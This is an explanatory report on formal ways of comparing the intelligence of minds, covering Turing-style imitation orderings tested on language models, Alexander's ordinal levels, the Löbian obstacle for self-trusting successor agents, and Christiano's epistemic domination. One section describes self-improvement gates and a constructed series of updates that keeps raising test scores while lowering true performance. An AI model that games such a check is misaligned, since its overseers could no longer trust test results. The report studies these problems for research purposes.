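Mitropolsky's theorem deals with this by changing the test so that B can also consult a fresh copy of itself, and by making two assumptions about the agents. When judging, each agent sometimes asks the other party to imitate any given third agent. And when an agent gets such a request, its response doesn't depend on the earlier conversation. The proof then runs as follows:

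1. While judging A, B sometimes asks for an imitation of C. A responds exactly as it would if someone had asked it directly to imitate C. B can't tell this from the response of another B imitating C, or it would be able to detect A.
2. C can't tell these two imitations apart either. If it could, B could ask a fresh copy of itself to play C, show it the conversation and use its verdict to detect A.
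3. B's imitation fools C, so A's does too.

Mitropolsky admits that the second step shows only that B could use this method, not that B would. The argument also requires a copy of B playing C to judge conversations as C does, and being able to talk like C doesn't guarantee this.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, prove a revised theorem that makes both of these explicit assumptions and no longer needs B to consult a copy of itself. It also shows how errors add up. Let α be B's advantage over guessing when it judges A, and β be C's advantage when it judges B. Suppose that B, when judging, plays the part of C judging an imitation of C in a fraction ζ of games. Then C's advantage when it judges A is at most

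ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

Here γ measures how much B's judging, when B imitates C, differs from C's own, and δ is the chance that A does worse when asked to imitate C directly than when imitating B imitating C. Dividing by ζ matters because a weakness that B rarely tests for barely raises B's success rate. If α is 0.01, ζ is 0.1, β is 0.05 and the other terms are zero, C may be right up to 65 percent of the time. So even if A passes against B and B passes against C at a threshold of 0.05, the theorem doesn't guarantee that A passes against C at the same threshold.

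### Can each detect the other?

Passwords can make two agents incomparable under the Turing ordering. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe an agent B that asks for a password stored in every copy of B. An agent A that doesn't know the password can't pass, however intelligent it is. They use the example for another purpose, but if A has its own password that B doesn't know, neither can pass against the other, so the ordering can't compare them at any useful threshold. The paper describes the ordering as partial where transitivity holds.

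In a variant of the test, A can talk to a real B beforehand and ask for the password. This works if B is careless. But B could keep a secret key and use it to answer random challenges, as computers do when they log in to one another, so that earlier conversations wouldn't reveal the key. Mitropolsky and colleagues leave such "password attacks" for future work.

The paper also reports the experiments that Mitropolsky had announced, which consisted of 2,160 games among nine language models available in late April 2026. With ε set to 0, the relation was transitive in just under 60 percent of the cases where transitivity could be checked.

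Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could usually detect each other's imitations after a few turns of conversation. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude's success rate rose from 40 percent with one turn to 90 percent with three or more. When Claude imitated Gemini, Gemini's success rate rose from 20 percent with one turn to between 70 and 80 percent with three to five. The two models are therefore incomparable unless the threshold is generous.

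Gemini seems to have failed mostly because it lacked information about Claude. After asking a real Claude a single question, it fooled Claude every time in the researchers' test. But a preliminary conversation made some imitations worse, including Gemini's imitation of Mistral Large, even though in theory it can't hurt because the imitator can ignore it. The researchers suggest that the imitator sometimes exaggerates quirks of the conversation it has just seen.

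To get a complete ranking, the researchers averaged how often each model fooled the others and how often it guessed correctly as a judge. This ranking broadly agrees with standard benchmarks, but weighting the two measures equally is a choice that affects the order. GPT-5.4 fooled other models 91 percent of the time but judged correctly only 55 percent of the time, while Gemini fooled them 73 percent of the time and judged correctly 81 percent of the time. Gemini had the highest average, but GPT-5.4 would come first if only imitation counted.

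GPT-5.4's results also show a flaw in the ordering. A poor judge is easy to fool, so other agents easily count as at least as intelligent as the judge. In the extreme case, a brilliant mathematician who always says "that's another me" is right exactly half the time, so every agent ranks at least as high as the mathematician.

Using the same third party to judge every pair removes this problem, and Mitropolsky and colleagues prove transitivity more easily for that version. But the ranking depends on the judge. In a small trial, Claude and Gemini as judges separated the models into levels, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B produced no hierarchy at any threshold above zero. A judge that could tell all the models apart would also produce no ranking, because no imitation would pass.

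### Does a failed imitation show less intelligence?

To imitate a child learning long division, a mathematician has to know which mistakes the child makes. If the mathematician gives the right answer where the child would forget to carry a digit, the child's teacher may notice the imitation. That failure would show that the mathematician doesn't know the child well, not that the child is better at arithmetic.

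*Capability Inversion*, an analysis of tests for telling people from AI systems, points out that an AI system can deliberately perform below its ability but not above it. The system may still fail such a test by doing "suspiciously well" at something it wrongly believes people can do.

An imitator's style can also give it away. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports an experiment in which people chatted with both a person and a language model. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, people judged it to be the human 73 percent of the time. Without a persona, the models did much worse. The instructions changed the models' manner but can hardly have improved their reasoning.

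Language models judging one another also ask about style. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the conversations they analysed included questions about topics such as identity, formatting or style, while about 63 percent included questions about subjects such as mathematics, logic or science. Only 7 percent relied on subject questions and had none about identity or style. In one game, Claude asked Gemini whether it was "performing 'Claude-ness'" more than usual.

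When the researchers told the judges not to use identity or style, most of the results they tested stayed about the same, but some changed, especially when Claude was the judge. Encouraging harder questions partly reversed those changes. So style explains some of the failed imitations, but probably not all.

Strong inference has the same difficulty with errors, because Alice must predict Bob's wrong answers as well as his right ones. If Alice is always right about the weather but can't predict when Bob will be wrong about it, she can infer everything about the weather that he can, but she doesn't strongly infer him.

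Failing to imitate someone is therefore weak evidence of ranking below them. Succeeding is better evidence of ranking at least as high, provided that the judge is good. Suppose A imitates B, and B is the judge. If B can solve a problem that A can't, B can use it to tell A from another B. So if A passes even though B searches hard for such problems, A can probably make most of the inferences that B knows how to test for in conversation. We learn very little about how well A reasons if B asks only about style.

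*How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* proposes a contest, with no outside judge, in which participants write questions for one another and earn rewards for questions that separate their capabilities. The contest involves no imitation, so participants don't need to copy anyone's mistakes or manner. But a question about a password that only one agent knows also separates two agents, so the contest would need rules to exclude questions that test only what a participant has stored.

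## Ordinal levels of intelligence and the design of a smarter successor

Most of the comparisons so far leave some pairs of minds unranked. Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* makes any two idealized agents comparable by giving each one a level based on how far it can count past infinity. Alexander uses these levels to argue that a machine working alone can't knowingly design a more intelligent one.

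### Counting past infinity

Ordinals are numbers that continue counting past all the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The ordinal ω·2 comes after all of those, and ω² comes after all the finite multiples of ω.

Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print other programs. A program is a "notation" if everything it prints is a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. The simplest program, "End", stops without printing anything, so it stands for 0.

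| What the program prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The program for 0 | 1 |
| The program for 1 | 2 |
| The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever | ω |
| The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on forever | ω·2 |
| The programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on forever | ω² |

All these programs are short. The one for ω starts with the text "End", prints it, wraps it in a print command, prints the result, and so on. The one for ω·2 runs the same loop but starts from the program for ω. The one for ω² keeps using its latest program as the starting text of a new loop.

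Ordinals that have a notation are called computable. The notations are the smallest collection of programs that fits the definition, so no notation prints itself. If one did, the ordinal it stands for would have to be greater than itself. Therefore no program can print exactly the notations, because it would then be a notation and would have to print itself.

### A level for each agent

Alexander's agents know only truths, and they know everything that follows logically from what they know. They are also mechanical, meaning that some program could list everything they know. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. A notation is itself a program, and to know it, the agent must know that the program is a notation. Having a copy isn't enough. For example, an agent that recognizes the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but no others, has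 level ω.

To apply this to a real machine, Alexander imagines ordering it to state every fact it knows about programs, notations and the knowledge of other agents, then cutting off its senses and letting it run forever.

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) compares the ordinals to a ladder that agents climb. For every agent, a good ladder should have a rung the agent can't reach, and this one does because no program can list all the ordinal notations. Climbing the ladder seems to take intelligence, since getting from 0, 1 and 2 to ω requires noticing a pattern and writing a program that continues it, and getting to ω² requires noticing a pattern among such programs. Alexander conjectures that each leap beyond all earlier techniques takes more intelligence than the one before.

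But an agent can also reach a higher level by being told things. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts a notation for a large ordinal because it trusts a mathematics professor. In the inferential ordering, by contrast, both reasoners start from the same premises. Alexander grants that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for his measure.

Alexander chose ordinals over ordinary numbers partly to handle cases where a master agent spends eternity designing other agents, each much more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If levels were whole numbers, the new agents would eventually overtake the master. With ordinals, they can have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on while the master stays at ω.

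Any two ordinals can be compared, so the levels rank all agents in a single order, with ties. Alexander doubts that intelligence can really be ranked this way, and compares the measure to an IQ test. Alexander also warns that a higher-level agent doesn't necessarily know everything a lower-level one knows.

Suppose Mia knows notations for all the ordinals below ω², so her level is ω². Noah knows notations only for the finite ones, so his level is ω. But Noah also knows that a certain program unrelated to ordinals eventually prints 7, and Mia doesn't. Mia has the higher level, but neither of them knows everything the other does. If Mia learns about the program, she knows strictly more than before, but her level is still ω².

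The levels preserve the inferential ordering in one direction. If A knows everything B knows, then A knows all of B's notations, so A's level is at least as high as B's. But if A's level is higher, it follows only that B doesn't know everything A knows. A may know everything B knows, or the two may be incomparable.

### Endorsing another agent

Alexander's main theorem gives a condition under which one agent must have a higher level than another. Agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows two things:

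- B is truthful, so that whatever B knows is true.
- Certain programs list what B knows. (More exactly, programs have numbers, and for every property of numbers that the agents can express, A knows a program that lists exactly the numbers that B knows to have that property.)

If A totally endorses B, A has the higher level. The proof goes as follows:

1. A knows a program, P, that prints exactly the programs that B knows to be notations.
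2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that P prints only notations.
3. A knows that any program that prints only notations is a notation, so A knows that P is one.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which B knows notations. That ordinal is B's level.
5. A's level is greater than every ordinal for which A knows a notation, so it is greater than B's level.

For example, if B knows only the notations for finite numbers, P stands for ω and A's level is at least ω + 1. A needs to know nothing about ordinals beyond the third step.

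It follows that no agent totally endorses itself, since its level would have to be higher than its own level, and that no two agents totally endorse each other. Wolpert's strong inference has both properties too. On self-endorsement, William Reinhardt had earlier proved that a mechanical agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

There is also no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their levels would decrease forever, which ordinals can't do. From ω, the first step down leads to a finite number, perhaps a million, and then at most a million steps remain. Logicians have constructed infinite descending chains of theories, but Alexander notes that these constructions work only in weaker languages than the agents here can understand.

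The converse of the theorem is false, because an agent can have a higher level than another without endorsing it.

### Does the endorser know everything the other knows?

Total endorsement alone doesn't put A above B in the inferential ordering. A knows that a certain program lists what B knows, but may not know what is on the list. This is like knowing that every statement in a sealed book is true. Alexander's theorem doesn't require its agents to know any facts about what particular programs print.

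If A also knows every true statement of the form "program n eventually prints m", then A can infer everything B knows. Suppose, for example, B knows that the number 12 has a certain property. A knows a program that lists the numbers B knows to have this property, and knows that this program prints 12. So A can infer that B knows 12 has the property, and therefore that 12 has it. The same method works for statements that aren't about any particular number, because one can add a trivial clause such as "and 12 = 12".

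A then knows everything B knows. A also knows that P is a notation, which B can't know, because B's level would then be higher than itself. A therefore ranks strictly above B in the inferential ordering.

A can easily meet this extra requirement if it has unlimited time, because it can run each program and see what it prints. The requirement can be very demanding when time is limited, since A might need only a minute to write down P but a thousand years to run it long enough to find out what B knows about some equation.

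### Can a machine design a smarter machine?

An intelligence explosion would happen if a machine designed a more intelligent machine, which designed a still more intelligent one, and so on. Alexander argues against this roughly as follows:

1. A machine that designs another machine knows its successor's code.
2. If the designer wants a highly intelligent successor, it will make sure that the successor believes no mathematical falsehoods. So it knows that its successor is truthful.
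3. The designer knows everything that follows from what it knows.
4. So the designer totally endorses its successor and has the higher level.

If this is right, a machine can't produce even one successor with a higher level than its own. Alexander adds that even people who don't think the levels measure intelligence should accept that a series of such designs must end, because no chain of endorsements is infinite.

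That second conclusion matters much less than the first. The theorem sets no limit on how long a finite chain can be, and people who worry about an intelligence explosion don't think it would need infinitely many generations, since a thousand might be enough. So the argument depends on whether the levels measure something important and whether the premises are true. Alexander claims only that the results make an explosion less certain.

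The first premise is plausible for a single designer. Even the developers of a trained AI model know its weights, the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. Alexander shows that choosing at random among several designs makes no difference. If the designer knows that the result will be truthful whichever design it picks, it knows that each design is truthful, so the theorem applies to each.

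A successor may also learn things after its creation that the designer doesn't know. Alexander suggests telling the designer what the successor has observed. This is a fair way to compare how well they reason, but it doesn't help predict what happens if nobody tells the designer. The successor's level could then overtake the designer's.

### Machines with two parents

Alexander allows one exception. Suppose two machines, S and T, build a third, U, together. Each writes part of the code and keeps it secret from the other. If S and T trust each other, both can know that U is truthful, but neither knows all of its code. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and U might have a higher level than either.

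Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which says that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. Even plants that usually fertilize themselves occasionally cross with others, for example when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen. Similarly, no infinite line of truthful machines can have a single designer in each generation if each designer knows its successor's code and knows that the successor is truthful.

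Secrecy can help to produce a better machine because S can have a lower level than U only as long as there is something about U that S doesn't know. Suppose that U has a higher level than S, and that T then shows S the rest of the code. U hasn't changed, but S now totally endorses it and so must have the higher level. S has learned from the code, which gave it a notation for an ordinal larger than any it could name before.

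Alexander doesn't give an example of two machines that produce a better one in this way. Working in pairs also has limits. If one machine designed both S and T, and can work out U's code and truthfulness from theirs, its level is higher than U's. Alexander speculates that people who want to limit how AI systems reproduce could build only one system or keep different systems apart, while people who want them to be robust might prefer variety.

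### Designs that nobody can prove truthful

The second premise is the weakest. Nobody can prove that a trained model believes no mathematical falsehoods. Its developers test it on a sample of problems and infer that it will probably do well on others. That inference may justify using the model, but it doesn't give them the kind of knowledge the theorem requires.

A designer can also improve on itself by guessing. Suppose it suspects, but doesn't know, that a certain program is a notation for an ordinal above its own level. It builds a successor with all its own knowledge plus the axiom that this program is a notation. If the guess is right, the successor is truthful and has a higher level than the designer. If the guess is wrong, the successor believes a falsehood. The theorem shows that the designer can't know in advance that a higher-level successor is truthful, but this doesn't make truthful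 higher-level successors impossible or even rare.

Evolution also produces improvements that no parent foresaw. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes John von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself from a blueprint. Random changes to the parts of the blueprint that control copying make the offspring sterile. But the machine can also have an extra module, and its offspring inherit any changes to that module, so more sophisticated machines can arise by mutation and inheritance.

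Designers who rely on guesses or mutations need a way to tell which results are better. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automated "gates", such as test suites, that accept or reject each proposed update to an AI agent. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. The proof uses an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

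Letting the gate use random numbers doesn't help. If such a gate had at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong on any update, a deterministic program could work through all the possible coin tosses and choose the more probable verdict, which would always be right.

A gate can still reject every bad update if it also rejects some good ones. For example, it could accept only updates that come with a proof that they are improvements. So the theorem rules out a gate that accepts every good update and no bad ones, but it doesn't rule out a long series of safe improvements.

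In practice, gates use tests of limited length. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can find an update that improves the test score, if there is one, by trying every proposal on a finite list. But they also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the agent's true performance.

That series is artificial, but in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe a related problem with real coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier researchers had favoured versions that scored well on programming benchmarks, assuming that modifying these versions further would also be more promising. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential to improve itself.

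### Designers with limited time

The third premise, that the designer knows everything that follows from what it knows, is false of every real designer. Alexander argues that the theorem holds even if the designer lacks the computing power to simulate its successor, because it can paste the successor's code into a larger program and reason about the result without running it. This seems right. The proof has only a few steps, so a designer with little time could still name an ordinal above all those its successor will ever name.

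But naming this ordinal doesn't help the designer do anything else that its successor can do. Suppose the clerk described earlier, who looks for proofs by checking every string of symbols, knows enough to endorse a machine that reasons from slightly weaker axioms but is much better at finding proofs. The clerk has the higher level, but the machine might prove a thousand theorems in an afternoon while the clerk proves none.

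Alexander accepts that successors might be faster and better at solving problems than their designers, at least at first, even while their mathematical knowledge declines. But most people who discuss an intelligence explosion mean growth in speed and problem-solving skill. A series of machines could get better at every practical task for a very long time while their levels fell, so the argument gives little reason to doubt that such an explosion is possible.

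### Agents that act only on proofs

In a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe a related difficulty that arises even if the successor isn't meant to be any smarter. They consider an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action meets its goals. The agent wants to build a successor with the same rule and proof system. They call such agents "tiling" because each approves of a successor much like itself, as in a repeating pattern of tiles.

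To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be good. The agent knows that the successor will act only on proofs, so it needs the principle that any action the system proves to be good is good. Löb's theorem says that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only if it can already prove A. The agent can therefore trust the successor's conclusions only if it can prove each of them itself. It usually can't do this in advance, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

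Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simple example. A machine is allowed to take an action once it has verified A. It builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but it can't conclude that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, though it already knows that the proof will pass.

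The obstacle resembles Alexander's theorem. In both cases, a designer must be stronger than its successor to know that the successor is reliable, so a line of designers who insist on such knowledge must get weaker. An agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system than its own, but not one with an equally strong system. Similarly, Alexander notes that a truthful machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself but can't know that the copy is truthful. The proofs differ, though, because Löb's theorem relies on sentences that refer to their own provability, while Alexander's agents don't even need to know arithmetic.

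### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to change the rule for acting so that if a proof of A allows the machine to take an action, a proof that A is provable does too. The machine can then act on its assistant's report.

Weaver shows that this doesn't always work. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that, for every number n, there is a proof that n passes some test, without being able to prove that all numbers pass. One example is the claim that n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in the machine's own system. If the claim is true, a finite check will prove it. If it is false, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. The machine can therefore prove that, for every n, the claim is provable. But if it could conclude from this that the claim is true for every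 n, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

Weaver's solution adds the concept of an "assertible" statement, which roughly means one that has a perfect justification. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. From "either A is true or A is provable" it can infer that A is assertible, because this follows in both cases. If it can show that "n passes" is assertible for every n, it can also infer that "all numbers pass" is assertible. The machine may act whenever it proves that the relevant statement is assertible.

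The system avoids paradox because it doesn't include the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. But the machine can't prove that its system is consistent, only that its consistency is assertible. The people who let it act on assertible statements have to rely on their own belief that the axioms are true.

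An agent that trusts its successors too readily can make the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent has to ring a bell once, at any time. It reasons that it doesn't need to ring the bell today because its successor will make sure it rings. If every successor reasons the same way, the bell never rings. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* discusses this "procrastination paradox" alongside the Löbian obstacle.

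The difficulty also affects logics that describe what agents know and believe. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard ones become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own knowledge or beliefs. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this inconsistency.

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but real agents can find only fairly short ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a version for short proofs as an open problem. The problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of A might be, given a proof of a certain length that A is true if provable. Without an answer, it is hard to say how much the obstacle matters for agents with limited time.

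Another approach is to stop demanding proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Such an agent can build a successor because it expects good results, even if it can't rule out bad ones. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would approve of successors like themselves, but the paper sketches proofs that they will under certain conditions.

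One of those conditions is that the agent makes no mistakes about which choices will be best for its later self. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens when it does make such mistakes. If they lose the agent at most a small amount of value, ε, then no change to itself looks more than ε better to the agent than staying the same. To remove this remaining incentive to change in the long run, the agent has to learn from experience in a way that shrinks its mistakes towards zero.

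*Seeking Collaborators*, a description of this research project, restates the problem as "when can one intelligence trust another?", which also covers successors the agent didn't design. MATS's page *Abram Demski*, on Demski's current research plans, describes a model for finding out when one idealized reasoner should trust another. Both reasoners learn over time, with one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress by AI.

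## When one mind is better informed than another, and who judges

So far, this report has treated a reasoner as either inferring a statement or not. But most beliefs come in degrees. If Tom puts the chance of rain at 40 percent and Rosa puts it at 70 percent, neither has inferred that it will rain, yet one of them may know more about the weather.

When we extend the inferential ordering to such beliefs, we shouldn't require Rosa to be at least as accurate as Tom on every question to rank at least as high as him, because that test is too strict. Suppose a fair die lands on 2. Tom learns nothing about the result, and Rosa learns only that the number is even.

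| Number | Tom's probability | Rosa's probability | Who is closer to the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the result) | 1/6 | 1/3 | Rosa |
| 4 or 6 (each) | 1/6 | 1/3 | Tom |
| 1, 3 or 5 (each) | 1/6 | 0 | Rosa |

Rosa knows everything Tom knows and one more fact, but her probability for 6 has doubled even though the die did not land on 6. Her estimate of the number, averaged over the possibilities, has also moved from 3.5 to 4, further from 2.

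Paul Christiano, in *Towards formalizing universality*, calls the strict standard "totally unachievable", because even someone who learns a true fact will almost certainly move the wrong way on some claims. To be at least as accurate as Tom about every quantity that depends on the roll, Rosa would have to give each wrong number a probability lower than his by the same proportion, say 1/12 instead of 1/6, and add the whole difference to the probability of 2. Evidence rarely has this effect, because it usually rules out some wrong answers and makes the other wrong ones look more likely.

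### Epistemic domination

Christiano instead asks how the two sets of beliefs look to a third party. Let Maya be the judge. She knows that Rosa will hear whether the number is odd or even and that Tom will hear nothing, but she hasn't seen the die herself. From her point of view, one set of beliefs, E¹, dominates another, E², if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

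The symbols mean the following:

- E is the judge's own expectation, and the vertical bar means "given that".
- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so an estimate of X is a probability.
- E¹[X] is the first mind's estimate of X, which the judge may not know.
- Φ(E¹, E²) is something the judge might learn about the two minds' beliefs, such as "Rosa's probability for 6 is above 1/4". It is "nice" if it is simple to define and if, roughly, finitely many approximate estimates are enough to establish it.

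So whatever Maya learns about the two minds' beliefs, her estimate of X must equal the estimate she then expects the first mind to have.

Rosa's beliefs pass this test against Tom's. Let X be 1 if the die landed on 6 and 0 otherwise. If Maya hears that Rosa's probability for 6 is 1/3, she works out that the number is even, and her own probability becomes 1/3. If she hears that Rosa's is 0, hers becomes 0. If she hears nothing, hers is 1/6, which is also the average of Rosa's two possible values, since they are equally likely. Tom's beliefs are the same whatever the die does, so hearing them doesn't change Maya's. But Tom doesn't dominate Rosa, because when Maya hears that Rosa's probability is 1/3, she adopts it rather than Tom's 1/6.

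Another person, Lena, learns only whether the number is above 3. If the die lands on 6, Rosa and Lena both give 6 a probability of 1/3. If Maya hears what each of them believes, she knows the number is even and above 3, so it must be 4 or 6, and her probability for 6 is 1/2. She no longer agrees with either of them. Neither Rosa nor Lena dominates the other, so they are incomparable.

The die example is about evidence, but Christiano is mainly interested in minds that draw different inferences from the same data, as in the inferential ordering. Suppose X is the middle digit of the answer to a long multiplication, which Rosa has worked out and Tom has guessed. A judge who hasn't done the sum will trust Rosa. The judge can't be logically omniscient, or she would already know the digit and wouldn't need to trust Rosa. How a mind reaches its beliefs matters too. A program that calculates the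 digit and a program with the right digit written into it give the same output, but the judge may trust only the one that calculates.

### Why the judge matters

Suppose another judge, Omar, has seen the die land on 2. His probability for 6 is 0 and Rosa's is 1/3, so in his judgment she doesn't dominate Tom, even though she knows more than Tom does. To dominate anyone, a mind must know everything the judge knows.

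A commenter on Christiano's post raised this problem using the example of a random number that only the judge has thought of. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, that once the judge knows the first mind's estimate of X, further facts about the two minds' beliefs shouldn't change her own estimate. This would let Omar rank Rosa above Tom, since nothing he hears about their beliefs changes his estimate.

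Christiano replied with a case that the new condition doesn't handle. Suppose the judge has secretly chosen one of two long multiplications, and X is the answer to the one she chose. The first mind has worked out both answers but doesn't know which multiplication she chose, so its best estimate of X is their average. The judge doesn't learn X from the average, but she would if she heard the two answers separately. The condition therefore fails, even if the first mind knows everything the second does.

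Christiano would prefer a definition that didn't depend on a judge, and suggests that it might use justified belief instead. But he thinks that philosophers, who have worked on justification for a long time, haven't made enough progress for this purpose.

It also matters that the definition covers every quantity, because domination on a short list of questions is not transitive. Suppose we care only about rain, which has a 50 percent chance, and that an instrument predicts it but has a 30 percent chance of being wired backwards. Rosa sees the instrument's reading, Tom sees nothing, and Lena knows only whether the wiring is backwards. Rosa dominates Tom, and Tom dominates Lena, because knowing about the wiring without the reading doesn't help the judge predict rain. But Rosa doesn't dominate Lena, since a judge who knows both the reading and the wiring can predict rain perfectly. If the wiring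 counts as a question too, Tom no longer dominates Lena, and the problem disappears in this example.

### What does a computation believe?

We can find out what people believe by asking them. Christiano wants to compare a question-answering system, A, with any computation C, including computations that don't answer questions. For A, he simply takes its answers as its beliefs. This would fail for someone who lied or who spoke only Spanish, but it suits people who want to use A's answers. For C, he suggests several methods:

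- Encode questions as inputs to C and treat its outputs as answers.
- Assume that C is trying to achieve something, and work out which beliefs would make sense of what it does. If a chess program makes a certain move, we might conclude that it believes Black will win a particular line of play.
- Ask what C's output depends on. If C outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, then C in a sense knows that the number is prime. Christiano isn't sure that this can be made precise, because it involves imagining that a mathematical fact was different.

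He doesn't choose between these methods. A epistemically dominates C, from a given judge's point of view, only if A's answers dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C.

No single system could do this for every C, because some computations are always more sophisticated, just as every sound mechanical prover has a better one. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems, A[C], with more resources for more complex computations. The family is "ascription universal" if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C. He hopes that A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C, perhaps with a constant factor more resources. One candidate is a debate between AI systems with a human judge, with longer debates for more complex computations. In practical versions, A[C] could also inspect C or train alongside it. However, he doesn't think any of his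 practical proposals would be universal without further ideas.

The requirement is demanding because A has to keep up with methods that nobody understands. Suppose C searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of photographs correctly, then runs that program on a new photograph. The program's past success is a reason to trust it, so the judge expects its beliefs about the new photograph to be fairly accurate. A can't ignore those beliefs just because A doesn't know why the program works.

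The problem looks manageable if the program deduces its answers from assumptions such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". A can check that the assumptions fit the past data, conclude that they are probably true, and make the same deductions. The problem is harder if the program simulates every atom in a room that contains two people. The simulation may imply a great deal about the people, but A can't tell what it implies without working out which patterns of atoms correspond to which facts about them. Christiano hopes that finding this correspondence isn't much harder than finding the program. He worries most about opaque methods that "just work".

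### Objections to the definition

A commenter objected that we can't deduce an agent's beliefs or preferences from its outputs without assuming something about how irrational it is. On this view, we decide what a computation believes rather than discover it. Christiano says elsewhere in the discussion that he doesn't assume there is any fact about what a computation believes. He requires A to compete with every reasonable ascription of beliefs, including odd ones. For example, we could say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what pleases God, but those beliefs would be easy to beat because nothing the program does makes them accurate.

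This answers the worry about choosing the wrong ascription, but the answer depends entirely on the word "reasonable", which Christiano calls the biggest source of informality in his definition. His guideline is that the ascription shouldn't do the hard work itself. Without such a limit, someone could factor a huge number and then credit a rock with knowing the factors, and A would have to match the rock. The rock clearly doesn't deserve the credit, but it is much less clear who does when a program's output needs a lot of interpretation, as the simulated atoms do.

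Another objection is that a judge may know too little to be trusted. To make a system of human reasoners safer, one might limit each person to short messages, which would prevent them from using much of what they know. The system then can't dominate anything from our point of view, because we have knowledge the system lacks. It might still dominate from the point of view of a judge who also lacks that knowledge, but a commenter asked why we should trust such a judge. If she expects that C can't trick A, she may be too ignorant to see the trick.

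Christiano replies with an example in which he convinces you that, if you didn't know much chemistry, you would expect a certain AI system to produce good outcomes. He thinks you should be "pretty happy", even though the system might cause a disaster that a chemist could foresee. This seems right only if we have no particular reason to think that chemistry matters. If the system will run a chemical plant, the opinion of someone who knows no chemistry is worth little. Christiano grants that trusting such a system "may or may not" turn out well, and he expects to change the definition before anyone relies on it.

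He does have a good reason for letting a judge decide, though. From a sufficiently well-informed point of view, C will sometimes trick A by luck, because C makes an assumption that A thinks is silly but that happens to be true. Tom is closer to the truth than Rosa about 6 for the same reason. No system can rule out such luck, so we can only ask that we have no reason to expect it.

### Errors that you can't predict

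Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of epistemic efficiency also depends on who is judging. Arbital calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong, though they may be far from the truth. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but nobody should be able to say it will guess 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are light. It knows they are light and would already have allowed for that.

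The main comparison is with financial markets. Share prices are often wrong, as sudden crashes show, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether heavily traded shares will rise or fall over the next month.

The argument for expecting efficiency relies on something very like the inferential ordering. If an agent has all your evidence, can make every inference you can, and corrects any bias it notices, you can't know about a bias it has missed. But an agent can be efficient relative to you without meeting these conditions. Tom is efficient relative to Maya about the die simply because neither knows how it landed.

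The definition can be read in two ways. The weaker reading only requires you to expect, before you hear the agent's estimates, that they will be right on average. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why this isn't enough. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and the expert always gives the correct box a probability of only 20 percent. You have no idea which box it is, so you expect the expert's probability for the left box to average 50 percent, the same as yours. But once you hear the expert's opinion, you know the prize is in the box the expert considers less likely.

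The comparison with markets suggests the stronger reading, because traders can see the current price and still can't predict which way it will move. On this reading, you adopt the agent's estimate when you hear it. The inverted expert fails this test. Rosa and Lena both pass with Maya as the judge, which shows that efficiency compares an agent with you and doesn't rank two other agents against each other.

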